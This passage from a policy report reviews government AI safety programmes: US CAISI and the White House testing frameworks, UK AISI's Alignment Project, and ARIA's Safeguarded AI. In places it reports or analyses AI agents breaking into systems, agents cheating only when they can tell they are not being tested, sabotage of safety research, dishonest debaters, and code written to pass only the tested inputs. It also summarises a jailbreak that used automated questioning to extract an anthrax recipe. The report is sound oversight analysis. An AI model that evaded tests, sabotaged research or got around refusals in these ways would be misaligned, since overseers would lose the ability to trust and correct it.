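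Trump also specified that the section must not be read as creating compulsory licensing. He did not mention CAISI. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, is only one of several officials whom the three lead agencies must consult. The order therefore puts a classified process under the NSA alongside CAISI's unclassified one, at least for cyber risks. The new benchmark does not cover tests for biological, chemical and nuclear dangers, which still depend on the older agreements.

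The distinction may matter less in practice. Before officials briefed companies in August, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. CNA writes that CAISI has a role in the framework, but outsiders cannot tell how large, because the White House finished it on time and then decided not to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still private in September.

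The review covers only "closed" models, whose developers keep the weights private, according to an AFP report in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. AFP suggests that officials exempted open models to help American companies compete with Chinese ones. But for security, testing before release matters more for open models. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after release, its developer can add safeguards or withdraw it, whereas nobody can recall an open model from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it.

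### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

During the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems, and calls for regulation grew. Trump responded with another voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* explains that the companies agreed to internal checks, risk assessments and outside reviews of what their models can do and how they behave. The accord seems to have no legal force, and the AP reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

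CAISI would be an obvious candidate for that job, since it already tests models from most of the signatories. But five days later, Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials, none of them from the Commerce Department: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, who oversees DARPA.

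The Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend what the federal government should do, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. The Force is also to examine how the government learns of AI-related breaches and how it could respond better under existing law. Nothing released by early October gave the Force power to enforce the accord.

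CAISI's management has changed, though its formal duties have stayed the same. CNA, citing The Information, reports that in about April Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage it: Michael Kratsios, who directs science policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The three senior CAISI officials whom the administration planned to move to the White House would report to them. A White House official gave poor coordination with the Commerce Department as the reason.

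Two former officials told the AP that CAISI staff have also been told to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. A director who can attend the meetings where decisions are made is more likely to delay a dangerous release, but if the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone overruled its scientists.

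### Is the system too informal?

A developer with a new model might now deal with the NNSA about nuclear weapons, CAISI about biology and the NSA about hacking. It may also have promised the president an outside review. Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the next president could undo them without Congress. The complaint that they are improvised is fair, though Democrats and Republicans may disagree about what should replace them. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that lawmakers attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, notes that the legal scholars Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein titled their analysis of the June order "AI Governance by Phone Call".

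Secrecy makes this worse for excluded companies. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners are unknown to the public and much of the industry. A small developer cannot easily volunteer for a review whose terms it has not seen. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

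Thierer thinks the system could be too strong, while other critics think a voluntary one is too weak. Both could be right, since a developer that wants federal contracts may feel it has little choice but to take part, while a reckless one that sells only to the public can stay away. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, said on LinkedIn that the United States still has no "statutory, predictable process" for judging the security of frontier models.

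The administration argues that light regulation balances safety against the speed it wants. Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), and has said he does not want restrictions that would put America second to China. Voluntary agreements are also quick, and CAISI had completed dozens of evaluations before Congress passed any law requiring them. Developers gave CAISI models without safeguards, which they might have resisted doing if they had expected it to punish them.

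A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified. A columnist makes a stronger argument for secrecy in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*. He writes that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so officials have no proper safety test to hide. He argues that the real value of early access is a head start in cyber attack and defence, which a government would naturally keep secret.

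The benchmark is secret because published test questions would soon turn up in training data, and a list of attacks the NSA considers serious would be useful to an enemy. The government could still say which kinds of model it reviews, how it chooses trusted partners and how many models it has asked developers to fix, without revealing any of the questions.

### More money for CAISI, and much more for Genesis

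A proposal in Congress would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its current budget. According to the AP, that would put its funding slightly ahead of its British counterpart's. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation more money and support. The company may think better testing is good for everyone. It may also prefer one federal tester with which it has an agreement to different rules in each state. The second motive is not sinister, but it makes OpenAI's support weak evidence that the market underfunds this work.

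The $100 million may have to wait until Congress settles federal AI law. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, the Great American AI Act has stalled in the House because members disagree about overriding the states. The bipartisan bill would combine light federal rules with a three-year ban on conflicting state laws. Enterprise DNA also doubts the bill will advance in this Congress. Its view of Congress deserves only modest weight, but the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and bills it has not passed by then will lapse.

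The administration has found money for AI more easily when the aim is to use the technology. One example is the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI-for-science programme, which Trump created by executive order, according to Executive Gov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use*. Press reports put its first-year spending at $434 million over 297 awards. These figures are plausible but may be only approximate, since the two rounds described earlier add up to 290 awards, with 278 small ones in July and 12 large ones in October. By the reported total, Genesis spent about 43 times CAISI's annual budget in its first year and 11 times the $40 million the Pentagon has announced for AI Forge.

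The Energy Department does not appear to have published how much of this goes to safety or assurance. Some surely does, in a limited sense. Scientists who use a model to predict how a reactor's steel will age have to find out how often the model is wrong, which is assurance for a stated purpose. If they let an AI agent run experiments, they will also need to keep it from damaging the equipment. Such work could produce useful methods, but the grant pays for better steel, and a team that gets its answer has little reason to study how the agent would behave elsewhere.

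NIST joined the mission in August through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026). The critical infrastructure centre is closer to security-focused research, though protecting a power grid with AI is a different task from making the AI itself trustworthy.

Genesis could make security-focused research harder to staff. Few people understand both nuclear weapons and machine learning, and a laboratory can now offer them well-funded scientific projects with results they can publish. They may prefer those projects to red teaming a chatbot in a secure room for a report that very few people will read.

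## The UK AI Security Institute and the Alignment Project

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models much as CAISI does, with about eight times the annual budget. Through its Alignment Project, it has also awarded £27 million to 60 outside teams studying how to make AI systems do what people intend. Some of the money came from companies whose models the institute tests.

### Testing by consent

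Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in November 2023, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him how fast their models were improving. He later said that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the government has backed the institute with £360 million. That sum must cover several years, since the institute's annual budget, at eight times CAISI's, is only about £60 million.

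The institute has roughly 100 employees, many from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Apart from senior leaders, nobody earns more than £145,000, and many staff turned down far higher salaries from AI companies.

A reporter watched four members of a team at the institute ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of questions until it gave them a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. It passes its findings to the company that made the model, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

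Developers also let the institute test models before release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but held it back from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement.

No law obliged Anthropic to do this. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and has no regulatory power, so it can't demand access to a model, delay a release or order a fix. Companies also don't tell its researchers how they trained their leading models, so researchers who find an odd behaviour during testing can't trace it to the training that caused it.

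The institute has partners that a university would struggle to match. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* names the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend British networks; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the armed forces; and the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a government-backed partnership. With the cyber centre and LASR, the institute's staff identify attacks that could do serious damage, work out which skills an AI system would need for each one, and write tests for those skills. They had built more than 80 automated cyber tests when they wrote the agenda. An academic could write such tests too, but would have to guess which attacks worry the people who defend the power grid.

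The drawback is that the institute does not publish all its methods, and it left the details of its work on dangerous science out of the agenda.

### Where the £27 million came from

The UK government launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. The first partners, listed in the government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined from industry. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy, and two smaller private backers, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund, also joined.

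In February 2026 the institute announced the 60 grants and said the fund had grown to £27 million. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* names OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three private funders as new partners. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a fifth of the total and nearly half of what the fund had gained since its launch.

AWS had offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits. If those credits count towards the total and researchers use them all, OpenAI and AWS together supply 39% of it. The institute does not appear to have published how much Anthropic, Microsoft or the British taxpayer put in. CIFAR's share is public. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR pays for four Canadian projects, at up to $165,000 a year each.

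These sums are small for the companies. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, calls the whole fund a rounding error compared with spending on AI development and asks how seriously its backers take it. OpenAI's pledges raise the same question. Its $200 million pledge to the Genesis Mission, though in kind, is about 27 times the $7.5 million it gave to the Alignment Project.

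The fund is close in size to AI Forge, but its rules are looser:

| | Alignment Project | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Total | £27 million (about $36 million) | $40 million |
| Usual maximum grant | £1 million | $1.5 million, not counting computing |
| Length | Usually 6 to 24 months | Up to 12 months |
| Who may lead a project | Researchers in any country | US citizens and permanent residents at US universities |
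| Applications per university | No limit | One per round |
| Results | Researchers own them; the fund gets a free licence | Open-source release preferred |

Alignment Project grants start at £50,000 and average about £450,000. Start-ups can also apply, though private backers may want shares in return for funding. The project normally pays monthly in arrears, which a university can manage more easily than a two-person team.

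UK AISI recommended in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that projects it funded directly should last only four to six months. It evidently made exceptions, as the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen has a two-year grant from DSIT that funds five full-time researchers.

### Choosing 60 projects from 800

The call drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Applicants had six weeks to write up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget. Experts at the institute, called "research sponsors", screened the proposals first, judging whether each was relevant, feasible, innovative and of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. UK AISI's *How to apply* scheduled a week for this, though 800 full-length applications would have totalled nearly a million words. For UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience*, an earlier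 round of 20 smaller grants, more than 150 external reviewers drew up the shortlist.

The sponsors shortlisted 101 proposals, and each shortlisted team spent several weeks improving its plan with a sponsor's help. That sponsor had no vote on the proposal, because the institute expected sponsors to favour proposals they had worked on. Expert reviewers and a moderation board chose the winners. About three in five shortlisted teams got a grant, or about one in 13 of all applicants.

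This coaching suits the fund's aim of attracting newcomers to safety research, who may have an excellent method but little idea which safety problem it fits. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, advertised the fund to users of Lean, a program for checking mathematical proofs. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) said he wanted more experts in complexity theory and other branches of theory to work on safety, including people who had never done so.

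In February, UK AISI promised to open a second round in the summer. By August, it had posted a notice on the website for *The Alignment Project* that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. Mathematicians who moved into the field on a short grant may therefore have to look elsewhere for their next one when they have just learned enough to be useful.

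### An argument about everyone's safety

DARPA justifies AI Forge by the needs of soldiers and intelligence officers. The British government also mentions national security, but it mainly argues that today's methods of controlling AI will probably fail on more capable systems, and that the consequences would be global. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets researchers two goals, which are to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to (AI control in the narrower sense) and to design systems that don't try to do them.

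This is closer to the economists' case than anything DARPA has written. If a British grant makes AI systems safer, people in Brazil benefit without paying, so every government is tempted to let others pay. A coalition is a sensible response. It also explains why British ministers are content to fund professors at Stanford and Yale, whereas DARPA would gain little by paying for research that the American armed forces could not use.

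Another of the British arguments weakens the case for public money. At the launch, the UK government called trust one of the largest barriers to AI adoption and promised that alignment research would remove it. If customers hold back because they don't trust AI, developers are losing sales and have a strong reason to pay for the research themselves. Irving called alignment "under-resourced", but neither he nor the government gave a figure for what companies spend on it.

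OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives a more specific reason to support outside research. The company thinks developers are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and huge computing power, but have no special advantage in theory. It also wants "uncorrelated" work, in case today's leading methods stop working as models improve. Suppose three developers each have a safety method with a 50% chance of failing. All three fail together one time in eight if the failures are independent, but half the time if they all result from the same mistaken assumption. An outsider who starts from a different assumption may then be more useful than a fourth team inside a company.

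That is a good argument for research outside the companies, but it doesn't show that taxpayers should pay for it, since OpenAI could give the same money to universities directly. The institute offered a pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed, and a name that other funders were willing to be associated with.

When the institute set up its earlier Challenge Fund, it asked for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The five criteria for the Alignment Project, in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, include no such condition. Economists and physicists probably would not have done this research without the funding, since they had plenty of other subjects to study. It is harder to say whether LawZero would have, because the non-profit won its grant for Scientist AI, a system it was already developing.

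### Debate, and a judge who can check only one number

The institute's list of research questions leans towards a method called debate, partly because its own staff have worked on it, including Irving, who helped invent it in 2018. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a question that is too hard for the human judge, and the judge decides who won.

Suppose an AI system claims that 1,024 invoices add up to £5 million, and the judge has time to read only one. The system must give a total for each half of the pile. Its opponent picks the half whose total it thinks is wrong, and the system splits that half in two. They repeat this until, after ten rounds, a single invoice is left for the judge to read. If the £5 million total is false, the total for at least one half must also be false, and the same holds at every later split. An opponent that can add will therefore always lead the judge to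 a false figure.

Few real arguments split neatly into parts. In a debate, a dishonest system could break a false claim into hundreds of plausible steps, so that even an honest opponent can't find the bad one. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, the opponent instead estimates how likely each step is to be true. This takes more computing as arguments get deeper and branch more. In its call for proposals, UK AISI asks theorists to eliminate the extra computing caused by either depth or branching, or to prove that nobody can. It also asks them to find a way to restore counterarguments and cross-examination, which the newer version leaves out.

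Success here would be easy to recognise because other mathematicians could check the proof, but the proof would not show that a trained chatbot debates in the way the theorem assumes.

### Three funded projects

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. They want to apply the same mathematics to AI systems. Part of their project is about memory, since an engineer can make an AI system forget but an employer can't make an employee forget.

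Suppose an agent acts as if cheating on a real task earns it 1 and cheating on a test costs it 20. If a share *q* of its tasks are tests, and it can't tell which, cheating pays only when

(1 − *q*) × 1 > *q* × 20.

Using 5% of an agent's tasks as tests is enough to deter it from cheating. But if the agent remembers earlier tests, it may learn to recognise them, and will then behave perfectly on every test and cheat on everything else, however many tests there are. Erasing its memory between tasks restores the deterrent but makes the agent worse at long jobs. The economists' theory will be useful if it predicts how real models behave when the rules or the memory change. A theorem about consistent, rational agents might not predict this, since language models are often neither consistent nor rational.

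At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make training more predictable. Training is a little like rolling a ball through a landscape in which lower ground means fewer errors. Two valleys can be equally deep even though the model has learned the intended goal in one and a shortcut in the other. Engineers usually can't predict which valley the ball will end up in. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball loses no energy to friction and so keeps moving. Researchers can then calculate the probability of finding it in each part of the landscape.

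Such a theory is testable. If it gives the first valley a 70% chance, about 70 of 100 training runs should end there. A count of 65 or 75 could easily be luck, but 40 would show that the theory is wrong. The researchers also want to steer training towards the aligned valley when the misaligned one is simpler, which is harder than predicting where training will end. They plan to try the method on transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots. A hundred runs are affordable with a small model but not with a frontier one, so they will have to extrapolate from small models to large ones.

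In another Stanford group, Ben Van Roy is studying a related question by developing a general mathematical model of how training can produce a catastrophically misaligned system, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*.

LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and a second checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, on the view that a system with no aims of its own has no reason to deceive anyone. Scientist AI is also meant to record where claims on the web come from and how far to trust them.

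Researchers could test the checker by planting errors in the hypotheses and counting how many it catches. They could also test whether people who read the exchange can predict what the system will do next. Without the second test, LawZero might build a system whose reasoning reads well but reflects little of the computation behind it.

Published results from the fund still seem scarce. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), an early example, acknowledges support from the fund and from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy. Alignment midtraining involves training a model, partway through its development, on documents about how an AI system should behave. OpenAI had published a study of the method in March, six months earlier. In this case, the fund was paying outsiders to test an idea that a developer was already investigating. That is a useful check, but weak evidence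 that the subject was neglected.

### Taking money and models from the companies

The fund's rules could let companies influence what it supports. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and any restrictions on publication depend on the funder. In its guidance, the UK AISI tells applicants to clarify a funder's requirements "before disseminating results". A team that found something embarrassing about a funder's model might have to discuss it with that funder before publishing.

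OpenAI says its grant did not influence the selection process and only allowed the institute to fund more of the proposals that reviewers had already vetted. This is plausible, since OpenAI joined months after applications closed. But Anthropic and AWS were partners from the start, and the institute does not appear to have published which funder paid for which project.

That information would matter for only some of the grants. A complexity theorist needs nothing from OpenAI and is unlikely to embarrass it. But the ELLIS team is studying whether models can detect when they are being tested, and its findings could cast doubt on several companies' safety results. It is therefore appropriate that the team's money comes from DSIT.

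Two members of the advisory board also have possible conflicts of interest. Bengio's non-profit won a grant, and the UK government lists as an adviser Sydney Levine, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, whose models the institute tests. The advisers guide the fund's direction, while a separate panel assesses the final applications. The institute considers conflicts of interest from the first stage, so Bengio and Levine may have had no part in choosing projects. It could show whether they did by publishing who stepped aside from which decisions.

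Companies have more leverage over the institute's testing than over its grants. The Alignment Project would lose a fifth of its money if OpenAI left, but no amount of funding could replace access to OpenAI's unreleased models if the company stopped sharing them. The institute therefore has the same reason as CAISI to be discreet. UK AISI describes one of its roles as "independent technical partner to labs", and being independent can conflict with being a partner.

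Taxpayers fund the institute's running costs. Its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, sold his early stake in Anthropic after he joined, when the company was worth a few billion dollars. By the time The New York Times interviewed him, Anthropic could soon be worth $900 billion, so he gave up a large gain for his independence.

The institute has also published findings that are unflattering to AI developers; its staff report major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. The Mythos results are weaker evidence of the institute's independence, because a finding that a model is alarmingly good at hacking is also publicity for its capabilities, and it fitted Anthropic's reason for holding the model back.

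Research on a model's own intentions is a better test, since no developer wants to hear that its product might work against it. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed models in simulated jobs as research assistants at a frontier developer and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found that the models were barely better than chance at telling test records from records of real use, which makes the results somewhat more believable. But they warn that a model might sabotage research only when confident of escaping notice, and that their tests could miss this, so the results do not clear the models.

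In July 2026 the institute issued a public report on a security incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5. In October it described plans for a more secure place to test dangerous capabilities. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) followed in November. This openness counts in the institute's favour, because the incident reflected on its own precautions as well as on Anthropic's model. Still, keeping quiet would have been difficult, because OpenAI, Meta and Google all had incidents to explain in the same few months.

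A softened finding would be much harder to spot. The institute shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies, so outsiders can't compare what it told a developer with what it later published. A company might ask for milder wording or a few weeks' delay, and testers who hoped to see the next model would have a reason to agree. The institute could reduce that pressure by committing to publish a short summary of every pre-release test by a fixed date, with sensitive details left out. The developer would know the terms before it handed over the model.

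## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The Safeguarded AI programme is a £59 million effort to develop mathematical proof that an AI system will stay within stated limits. UK AISI, by contrast, learns about systems mainly by testing them. The programme is funded by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that backs high-risk research, much as DARPA does, and also helps to fund the Alignment Project. Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027, but ARIA has already abandoned much of the original plan.

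David Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed the programme and was its first director. In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argued that tests can reveal a danger but give little confidence that none exists, because users will write prompts that the testers never tried. He wanted a limit on risk that holds under every plausible condition. He wrote that very little research was going into such guarantees because most people thought they were impossible or too slow and costly to be worthwhile.

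Companies are right to ignore a method that won't work, so this neglect doesn't prove a market failure. But ARIA exists to bet on neglected methods that might not work. Each of its programmes is supposed to seek something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". That condition later determined what happened to a large part of Safeguarded AI.

### How the gatekeeper works

Dalrymple called his safeguard a "gatekeeper". Suppose an AI system decides each hour how much wind power to send over a line that can carry 100 megawatts.

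Engineers, with help from AI, first write a formal model of the relevant part of the world. In this case, the actual flow is the scheduled flow plus a forecasting error. The error follows a bell curve centred on zero. The engineers know only that its standard deviation is between 3 and 4 MW, so the model includes the whole range.

Next they write a specification requiring that the chance of a flow above 100 MW in any hour be less than 1 in 10,000. The AI system then proposes a schedule and a proof that the schedule meets the specification, and a checker accepts or rejects the proof.

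| Proposed schedule | Chance of overload if the standard deviation is 3 MW | If it is 4 MW | Checker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 MW | 0.3 in 10,000 | 13 in 10,000 | Reject |
| 84 MW | Less than 0.001 in 10,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 | Accept |

The 88 MW schedule may well be safe, but the proof has to cover the whole range of standard deviations. Since a wider bell curve always makes an overload more likely, checking the worst case, a standard deviation of 4 MW, is enough. Keeping the chance of an overload below 1 in 10,000 takes a margin of about 3.72 standard deviations, or 14.9 MW, so the checker can accept schedules up to about 85 MW. By the rule of three, testers would need 30,000 hours, or more than three years, without an overload to support the same claim.

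A real grid has thousands of lines, and its controller might be a neural network, so the proof would be far harder to find. Dalrymple planned to have AI find it. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, just as it takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 but only a moment to check that 89 × 97 works. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, provided the checker is simple enough for people to verify.

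In one version of the design, the system also has a backup controller, perhaps a crude rule that cuts the flow to 60 MW. Before each action, the checker must confirm that the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If it can't confirm this in time, the backup takes over. The system therefore always has a safe action available, as long as the model is accurate.

Mathematics can't determine how much risk to accept. A line run every hour with a 1 in 10,000 chance of overload would overload about once every 14 months. To limit the chance to 1 in 10,000 per year, the engineers would have to keep the schedule below about 78 MW and waste more of the wind. Dalrymple wanted the people affected to deliberate over such choices, and ARIA has funded social scientists to work out how.

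### The original plan

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each meant to answer a different objection from sceptics: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that an AI system trained to meet such a specification would perform too badly to compete, and that nobody would use it even if it performed well.

The first area covers theory and software. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active, most at British universities. Researchers are developing a common mathematical language for models, specifications and proofs. A power grid needs such a language because engineers usually use different kinds of mathematics to describe its smoothly varying currents, its on-off switches and the random weather that affects it. Most of the grants seem to be small. The University of Oxford, for example, received £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000 for three of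 the projects. ARIA set aside £14.2 million for three to six teams to develop the software and its user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

The second area was machine learning. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, £18 million was to go to a single non-profit, which would adapt frontier models to write formal models, search for proofs and train controllers that a checker could verify. A method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also work for a harmful one. Dalrymple wanted the non-profit to have excellent cybersecurity and a board whose only duty was to ensure that releasing its work did more good than harm.

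In the third area, teams would apply this work to real industries. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams took part, two of them led from Oxford. Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. ARIA planned to follow these small projects with a second round that would put safeguarded systems into use.

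### What ARIA dropped, and why

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning organisation in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. ARIA had already offered up to five teams three and a half months of funding to prepare full proposals. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities he had planned to fund would arrive soon "by default", and that ARIA would probably have chosen no winner.

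This is unusually direct evidence about the gap between companies and public research. ARIA, a public agency, identified work that it thought companies would not do, set aside nearly a third of its budget for it, and then concluded that companies would do it anyway. It was right to stop under the condition it had set. But ARIA's conclusion is a forecast, and it covers only the ability to write models and proofs. ARIA did not expect companies to supply the common language, the checker or an agreed view of acceptable risk.

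The £18 million went to theory and software instead. ARIA will release the tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes frontier developers will train their models on them. An AI system rewarded for passing tests can cheat by writing code that works only on the tested inputs, whereas a proof has to cover every input.

ARIA later cancelled the second round of industrial projects for a different reason. It had hoped to show companies that they could sell powerful AI more safely inside systems with proven limits than through a chatbot that will attempt almost anything. This made sense only if the most dangerous models were not generally available, since customers who could get an unrestricted model would not need a restricted system. The programme's main web page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that AI progress had disproved that hypothesis.

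Nora Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* drops Dalrymple's hope that the leading AI powers would agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with proven limits. In his simplified model of their choices, such a deal could hold if it made advanced AI safe within 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI in the meantime. Ammann writes that timely agreement has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

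| Part of the programme | Original plan | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and software | A common language, a proof checker and interfaces | Kept, with more money and a wider scope |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Industrial applications | Nine small projects, then systems in real use | Small projects run to completion; second round cancelled |
| Cybersecurity | No separate area | £22 million for eight projects |

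The programme's purpose has changed more than the table shows. Dalrymple aimed to limit powerful AI systems. Ammann mainly wants to use AI to prove that other things are safe, starting with software that attackers might target. The mathematics is similar, but even a perfectly verified web browser does not restrain an AI system that attacks it.

### Proving that software is secure

The new direction has a precedent in HACMS, a DARPA programme of the 2010s. Engineers in that programme wrote formally verified software for real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and red teams struggled to break it. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

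Such proofs used to take a great deal of labor. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its call for cybersecurity proposals, notes that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is roughly a line and a half per person per working day. AI might do the work much faster. ARIA cites a benchmark of 12,504 specifications on which language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one programming language and 27% in another. The models were given the specifications, so the results are little evidence of how well they would do the harder job of deciding what to prove.

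ARIA offered £20 million in May for three to six "blue teams" and one independent red team. In each eight-week sprint, the blue teams build and verify a software component for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and the blue teams spend the last week studying the results and choosing the next target. This lets ARIA raise its ambitions as AI improves, without changing the teams. Blue teams keep ownership of their software but must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check their claims.

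ARIA has since chosen eight projects and is backing them with £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. The call remains open to new blue teams, with awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, so a typical team gets several times as much as an AI Forge project for 10 to 15 months' work.

### Where does the formal model come from?

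The main objection to proof-based safety is that most real settings have no formal model good enough to prove anything useful about. In the grid example, suppose that forecasting errors during storms have a standard deviation of 6 MW rather than 4 MW. The 84 MW schedule then has about 1 chance in 260 of overloading the line during a storm, even though the proof is still valid for the model, which doesn't include storms.

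Dalrymple responded first by looking for industries in which scientists already understand the parts and the difficulty is the number of parts. Models of these industries can represent uncertainty as a range of values. If the engineers extend the range to 6 MW, the proof also covers storms, but the highest acceptable schedule falls from about 85 MW to 78 MW.

He also wanted software to compare incoming data with the model while the system was running. If the model's errors have a standard deviation of 4 MW, one of more than 12 MW in either direction should occur about once a fortnight. Three such errors in a day would be strong evidence that the model was wrong, and the backup controller could take over before an overload.

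Defenders of formal models can add that testing also relies on assumptions. Testers assume that their tests resemble real use, often without writing down what that means. The assumptions in a formal model are written down, so critics can challenge them.

These answers are good for a power line but much weaker for a chatbot. To prove that a chatbot will never help somebody build a weapon, engineers would need a model of what people already know and what they will do with an answer, and nobody has one. Dalrymple's criteria for choosing applications would rule this case out. General-purpose chatbots are among frontier developers' main products, so even complete success on power grids would leave much of the safety problem unsolved.

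ARIA's change of course doesn't prove the objection right, because ARIA doesn't say that formal models turned out to be impossible. But it cancelled the round of projects that would have best tested the objection, and moved to a field where the objection is weakest. Software is already written in a precise language, so it is much closer to a formal model than a hospital or a harbour is. ARIA argues that attacks carried out purely by sending data to a machine have a limited number of routes, and that engineers can in principle describe them all.

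ARIA admits that a specification may be incomplete and that engineers often lack the formal definitions needed to write one. A processor's behaviour is typically described only in prose documents hundreds of pages long, which two manufacturers may interpret differently. ARIA also excludes attacks that rely on tricking people, badly configured systems or tampering with suppliers. It estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cybercrime. Criminals who can no longer break the software may turn to tricking its users.

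In one of the call's sample projects, a team would verify the software that decides which devices on a private network may connect to one another. The proof would cover adding a device, changing its keys and removing it, but would assume that whoever issues the identities has issued them correctly. If an impostor persuaded a clerk to register his laptop, the verified software would still let him in.

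Ammann still hopes to extend the work to power, transport and medical devices, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. The programme ends that December, which leaves little time to test the original idea on a real power grid.

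## Programmes in Canada, the European Union, Singapore and China

Nearly all the leading frontier developers are American or Chinese, so Canada, the European Union and Singapore have less influence over how companies build the most capable models. Each uses public money and effort differently. Canada gives grants and has made one very large speculative investment, the EU buys tests to enforce a law, and Singapore gets researchers from rival countries to agree on priorities. China also funds research on explainable AI, but mostly to make AI more useful to science and industry.

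### Canada

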